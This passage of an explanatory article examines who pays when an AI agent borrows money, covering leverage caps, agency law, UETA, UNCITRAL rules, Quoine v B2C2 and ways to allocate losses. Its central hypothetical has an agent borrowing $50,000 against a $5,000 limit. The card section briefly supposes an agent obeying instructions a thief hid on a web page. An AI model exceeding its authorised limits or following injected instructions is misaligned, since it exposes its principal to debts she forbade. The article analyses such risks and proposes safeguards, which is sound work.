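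A fixed leverage ceiling would solve most of this problem. If the agent may never exceed 3×, whatever the volatility, it loses at most $9,000 of the $10,000 in a 30 percent price gap and owes no debt. The volatility cap is then stricter than the ceiling only for assets with daily volatility above about 3.3 percent. For stablecoins, currencies and other assets whose prices move very little, a 3× ceiling may be stricter than necessary, and a principal could raise it after considering the asset's largest plausible price gap.

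By this standard, the EU's leverage cap for major currency pairs is loose. A pair with 8 percent annual volatility moves about 0.5 percent on a typical day, so the formula allows 20×, while the EU rules allow 30×. The EU can allow more partly because negative balance protection makes the provider pay any loss beyond the client's balance after a large price gap.

The cap also needs a sensible estimate of volatility. If an agent uses only the past week's volatility, it can borrow more after a quiet week, then has to sell when volatility jumps. Using the higher of the past month's volatility and the past two years' would make the cap steadier. The DX Research Group recommends building the volatility adjustment into the tool that places orders, because its agents didn't reduce their positions when prompted to calculate the risk. The tool can then reject a 5× position in an asset whose cap is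 1.7×.

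## Who owes the money when an agent borrows?

Suppose a shop owner tells her AI agent that it may borrow up to $5,000 to buy stock. The agent borrows $50,000 in her name and loses it all in a leveraged trade. Under US law she will probably owe the lender the full $50,000, unless the lender knew about her limit or agreed to a contract that protects her.

### If an employee had borrowed the money

Courts have long experience with human representatives who exceed their instructions, so it helps to consider first what would happen if an employee, rather than an AI agent, had borrowed the $50,000. An employee has actual authority to do what the employer has permitted, which here means borrowing $5,000. If the lender knew of that limit, the shop owner doesn't owe the other $45,000, though a court might still hold her to the $5,000 she approved.

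The employer owes the full $50,000 if the employee had apparent authority, which means that something she said or did led the lender to reasonably believe she had approved the loan. For example, she may have introduced the employee as her finance manager and repaid an earlier $40,000 loan without complaint. The employee's own assurance to the lender isn't enough.

Saylor Academy's *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* describes how Allen A. Funt Productions gave its bank certificates that authorised an accountant to use the company's checking accounts. The accountant wrote checks to himself for several years. The company sued the bank for negligence, but the court dismissed the claim because a third party may rely on an express authorisation. A court could apply the same rule to a principal who gives an AI agent the login to a credit line.

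A person can also become liable for a loan by staying silent. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces parts of an influential summary of US agency law. Under its estoppel rule, someone can be liable if she carelessly leads a lender to believe that a loan is on her account, or if she knows the lender believes this and takes no reasonable steps to correct it. Under the Restatement, a hidden principal also can't rely on secret instructions that give a representative less authority than a lender would expect. If courts applied that rule to blockchain loans, a principal whom the lender had traced through an anonymous address couldn't escape liability by revealing a private $5,000 borrowing limit.

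The loan contract can change the result. The table assumes that the shop owner can afford to pay, and leaves out interest.

| Situation | Shop owner pays | Lender loses |
|---|---|---|
| The lender knew of the $5,000 limit | At most $5,000 | At least $45,000 |
| The lender reasonably believed she had approved $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| The loan has no recourse and $10,000 of collateral | $10,000 | $40,000 |
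| The loan contract caps her liability at $5,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 |

A lender that gives up recourse will usually want more collateral or higher interest, because the borrower then has a reason to gamble. Liability caps can also work against the shop owner. Software companies commonly cap their liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the past year. If she pays $20 a month for the AI agent, she could recover at most $240 under such a cap.

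She also can't wait to see how the trade turns out before deciding whether to accept the loan. If the trade had made money and she had knowingly kept the profit, a court would normally treat her as having approved the loan after the fact, and she would have to repay the whole loan.

If an employee borrows beyond his limit, the shop owner can sue him for disobeying her, and a lender who didn't know of the limit can sue him for claiming authority he didn't have. Neither the owner nor the lender can recover anything from an AI agent that does the same.

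### Why the law treats an AI agent as a tool

Traditional agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons. The Restatement defines agency as a consensual relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and under that other person's control. Software can't legally consent, and the Restatement's commentary treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

This can leave the shop owner worse off than an employer. An employer can sometimes avoid a contract by showing that the employee lacked authority, but it is much harder to escape one by showing that your own equipment malfunctioned. Her $5,000 instruction resembles a machine setting, which the lender cannot see.

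*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues against applying agency law directly to software. The paper instead uses the law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to keep an agent within its authority. Part of the solution it proposes is the API, the interface through which one program uses another. In the shop owner's case, the lender's API could reject any request above $5,000, which would be better than a lawsuit because the loan would never be made.

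Desai and Riedl also find that computer science currently has no equivalent of the duties of loyalty that bind human agents, and they propose training AI models to follow these duties. If the agent's developer earned a 1 percent commission from lenders, it would make $50 on the loan the shop owner wanted and $500 on the one she got. A human agent with that conflict of interest would normally have to disclose it and get her consent.

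Another proposal, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021), is to treat AI like an employee rather than like a product, an animal, an electronic person or a slave. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. That rule would help someone whom an AI agent injures or defrauds, but it is less useful to a lender seeking repayment of an ordinary loan, because that dispute is about who is bound by a contract.

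### Contracts that no person has read

US law does not require a person to review each electronic contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, allows programs to form contracts with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did (quoted from the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* page). Every state except New York has adopted UETA, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act (text on Justia) also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

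UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Its official commentary counts the acts of a person's software as that person's own, and gives the example of a computer that orders goods when stock runs low. The shop owner could argue that a $50,000 loan was not her act because she had forbidden it, but she would probably lose if the lender had no reason to know she had. However, the drafters expected that software might one day learn and change its own instructions, and they left room for courts to interpret the Act accordingly.

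UETA's rule for mistakes protects people who make errors when dealing with someone else's software, but it doesn't cover errors by their own AI agents. If the shop owner had typed $50,000 instead of $5,000 into a lender's automated form that gave her no chance to correct it, she could cancel the loan, provided she notified the lender promptly, returned the money and hadn't benefited from it.

The borrower can protect herself by agreeing with the lender on a checking procedure, such as confirming every request above $5,000 through a second channel. Suppose her agent then adds a zero by mistake. If she follows the procedure but the lender skips a step that would have caught the error, UETA lets her avoid the effect of the mistaken request. Without such a procedure, she has to rely on the general law of mistake.

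UETA applies to an ordinary loan agreement but not to matters governed by most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including its rules on security interests. A lender that wants collateral must therefore meet those rules separately.

### The UN's model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2024), explicitly covers software whose output is unpredictable. The parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, and an unexpected result alone does not change this.

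According to UNCITRAL's *Guide to Enactment*, courts should attribute an action to the person with the strongest link to it. They can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The shop owner deployed the agent and stood to gain from the loan, so the borrowing would almost certainly be attributed to her. Whether she must pay depends on other law, because attribution only identifies the person behind the action. She also keeps any claim she has against the company that supplied the agent.

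An optional article would help her more. It prevents the lender from relying on an action that the shop owner could not reasonably have expected, if the lender knew or should have known that she didn't expect it. She would have a strong case if her agent had sent the lender a signed document with the $5,000 limit, but the article probably wouldn't help if the limit appeared only in her private instructions.

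The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it, but businesses can put similar rules in their contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting such terms for the European Law Institute (ELI), which hasn't yet approved them (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). The ELI adopted separate model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

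### Quoine v B2C2

A Singapore case shows how hard it can be to undo a bad trade between programs. Quoine ran a crypto exchange and placed about 98 percent of the market-making orders there, which are standing offers that let others trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin.

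By 19 April few orders were left. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine to trade on margin. The exchange's software valued their positions using the remaining orders, wrongly flagged the customers as possibly unable to repay, and began buying ether at the best available price to close the positions.

The best price available was roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2, another market maker, had programmed its software to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoins per ether if it couldn't find enough market orders. The normal rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, the two customers bought about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoins. They didn't have enough bitcoin, so their accounts went negative. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

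In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. Under Quoine's terms, a completed order was irreversible. Quoine argued that a risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court agreed with the trial judge that the statement did not.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake. The court disagreed. Both programs had worked as designed, and the customers were mistaken in assuming that the exchange would function properly, not about a term of the trades.

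Even if it had been, B2C2 would have had to know about it. The court examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer because the programs always gave the same output for the same input. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that mistake. He wasn't. He had added the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. The court said anything the programmer or operator learned later, up to the moment of the trade, would also count.

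This test fits AI agents less well. A model can give different answers to the same question, and nobody programs each price in advance. Suppose a lender's broken data feed makes it offer $50,000 at almost no interest, and the shop owner's agent accepts after writing in its log that the rate must be an error. The shop owner hasn't read the log, and the model's developer has never heard of the lender. If only human knowledge counts, the lender may have no remedy for a mistake that the agent had recorded. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on the user's state of mind but left the question to judges.

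The case also shows that margin borrowers can be bound by trades that result from an exchange's error. Quoine's error caused the two customers' positions to close, but their contracts with B2C2 were still valid, so any remedy would have had to come from Quoine.

### Cards and brokerage accounts

If the AI agent had instead charged the $50,000 to the shop owner's credit card, US card rules might not protect her. Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use is unauthorised only if the user has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

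The official commentary to Regulation Z says that a cardholder who lets someone use a card is liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card. The commentary is about people, and an issuer could argue that software is the cardholder's own way of using the card. Either way, the shop owner would probably owe the $50,000.

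If a thief stole the card number from the shop owner's agent, she would owe at most $50. Her liability is less clear if a thief hides instructions on a web page and the agent obeys them. She could argue that the thief made the purchase, while the issuer could argue that her own agent did. She can also dispute a charge if the seller never delivered the goods, but not just because her agent bought too many.

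Brokers' terms put even more of the risk on the customer. Robinhood, for example, makes customers assume all risk for their agents' trades and warns that AI-driven strategies may be hard to stop in real time. If the shop owner's agent had borrowed $50,000 in a margin account with another broker on similar terms, a court or arbitrator would probably hold her to those terms. She chose the agent and gave it access, and the broker couldn't see her $5,000 instruction.

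She would have a better case if the broker had also made a mistake. US securities law voids any contract term that waives compliance with that law or with FINRA's rules, so a broker can't use its terms to escape its duty to check orders before they reach the market. But courts have generally not let customers sue directly over breaches of margin rules, and most brokers require disputes to go to arbitration, so clear precedents may be slow to appear.

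In the EU, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance against the consumer. Under this rule, customers could more easily challenge a term that made them pay for the broker's software failures than one that made them pay for the actions of an agent they chose.

### What regulators can reach

Most financial regulation applies to firms that provide services to customers, and the developer of a customer's AI agent may not count as such a firm. Under US law, a securities broker is a person in the business of carrying out securities trades for others. A developer that only licenses software could argue that its customers make the trades themselves. The developer might then not have to pass the exams or follow the rules of conduct required of human brokers.

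The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has wider powers. It can act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, which could include those of a company whose AI agent borrows for consumers. These powers cover consumer finance, so they would not normally help the shop owner with a business loan.

The gap is clearest for bank deposits, which are loans from customers to a bank. An AI agent told to "get the best interest rate" might move a customer's savings whenever another bank pays more. If many agents did this at once, a sound bank could run short of cash, because it has put most of its deposits into long-term loans. US law restricts weak banks from taking deposits through brokers, who are known for moving money quickly, but it regulates the banks rather than the brokers.

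Those restrictions might not work for AI agents. The law's definition of a deposit broker excludes agents whose primary purpose is something other than placing deposits, which could describe a general assistant. A bank can see that a customer has connected an outside service, but not whether an AI agent is choosing where the money goes. Regulators could make banks hold more cash against connected accounts, but that would reduce lending and penalise customers who only use budgeting apps. Congress could instead let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, regulate these agents directly, for example by limiting how fast they can withdraw money.

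### Five ways to divide the loss

Lawmakers could also change who pays when an AI agent borrows too much. A good rule should compensate the lender and give someone who can prevent the loss a reason to do so.

Suppose the shop owner has $20,000 in total, and the lender could not have known about her limit. A safeguard that costs $200 a year would cut the annual chance of the $50,000 loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. It would prevent an average of $750 in losses a year, so it is well worth the money. Whether she would buy it depends on how much of the loss she would have to pay.

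| Rule | Lender recovers | Lender loses | What the safeguard saves the shop owner per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is fully liable | $20,000 | $30,000 | $300 |
| She is liable only up to a $5,000 fund | $5,000 | $45,000 | $75 |
| A company with $10,000 of capital borrows | $10,000 | $40,000 | $150 |
| She is fully liable and has $25,000 of insurance | $45,000 | $5,000 | $300, plus any discount |
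| The developer alone is liable | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |

Full liability gives the shop owner a reason to buy the safeguard and to limit the agent's access to credit, which she can do more easily than anyone else. But the lender still loses $30,000 because the owner can't pay. The main disadvantage of full liability is that one software error could bankrupt her.

#### A dedicated fund

Under Roman law, enslaved people could not own property, but a master could let them manage a fund, the *peculium*. Creditors could usually claim from the master only up to the fund's value. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium" for robots, which would similarly limit what their owners owe.

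The Roman rule had exceptions. The master was liable in full if he had ordered the transaction or put the slave in charge of the business it was part of, and he had to pay back any benefit he received. A modern version would need similar exceptions. Otherwise the shop owner could tell her agent to borrow $50,000 for a gamble, keep any profit and offer the lender only the $5,000 fund if the gamble failed.

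In the example, the safeguard saves the shop owner only $75 a year, so she wouldn't buy it. The lender would save $675 and could make the safeguard a condition of the loan. A dedicated fund therefore works best with professional lenders who know about the limit and can protect themselves. They would also need proof that the money is still in the fund. A smart contract could hold the fund and stop the principal from withdrawing it until the debt is paid. Roman masters could deduct what the slave owed them before creditors received anything, but a modern fund should pay the principal last.

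#### A company for the agent

The shop owner could form a limited company to own the agent's wallet and borrow in the company's name. The software would still be a tool, but the borrower would be a legal person that a lender can sue. If the company had $10,000 left, the lender could recover that much but normally couldn't claim the shop owner's other assets unless she had guaranteed the loan.

A minimum capital rule protects lenders less than it seems to. Germany requires €25,000 of share capital for its standard private limited company, while US states generally require none for an ordinary one. Even where there is a minimum, the company can spend the money once it starts trading, so the agent could lose its $10,000 along with the $50,000 loan, and the lender would get nothing. To protect the lender, lawmakers would need to require the company to keep the capital in reserve, as regulators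 do with banks and brokers.

Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts if they used it to commit fraud or mixed its money with their own, but this is too uncertain for a lender to rely on. Most lenders would probably either refuse to lend or ask the shop owner for a personal guarantee, which would restore her full liability.

#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance protects the lender better than any other rule that keeps the shop owner liable. The insurer pays $25,000, the owner pays her $20,000, and the lender loses only $5,000.

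The insurer would have a reason to demand the safeguard, because it would cut expected claims from $500 a year to $125. The insurer could then offer a discount of up to $375. But it would first need reliable data on how often agents borrow too much, and there is very little. The policy might also exclude debts that the customer took on by contract, in which case it wouldn't cover the agent's borrowing.

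Insurers are used to unrelated accidents, but a faulty model update could make thousands of agents fail on the same day. If 10,000 insured agents each caused a $25,000 claim, the insurer would owe $250 million. Premiums set to match its expected claims would bring in $5 million a year.

#### Developer liability

The developer of an AI agent can correct a fault for every customer at once. If the developer had to pay the whole loss, the safeguard would save it $750 a year for each customer like the shop owner. But she would have no financial reason to set a limit on the agent, and the lender would have little reason to check whether the loan was authorised. A better rule would reduce the developer's share when the customer or lender had been careless.

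The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). This would clearly cover a stranger whose computer an agent hacked, but it is less clear whether it would cover a lender who willingly made a loan. The shop owner might not count as a third party either, because she is the developer's customer.

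Several companies may also have contributed to the error, including those that trained the model, built the borrowing tool and ran the wallet. The shop owner's instruction to "borrow up to $5,000" may have been ambiguous, since it could mean in total or for each order. If she had used a free tool like agent-credit, whoever wrote it might have no money to pay a claim, and the lender would then recover none of the $50,000 it was owed.
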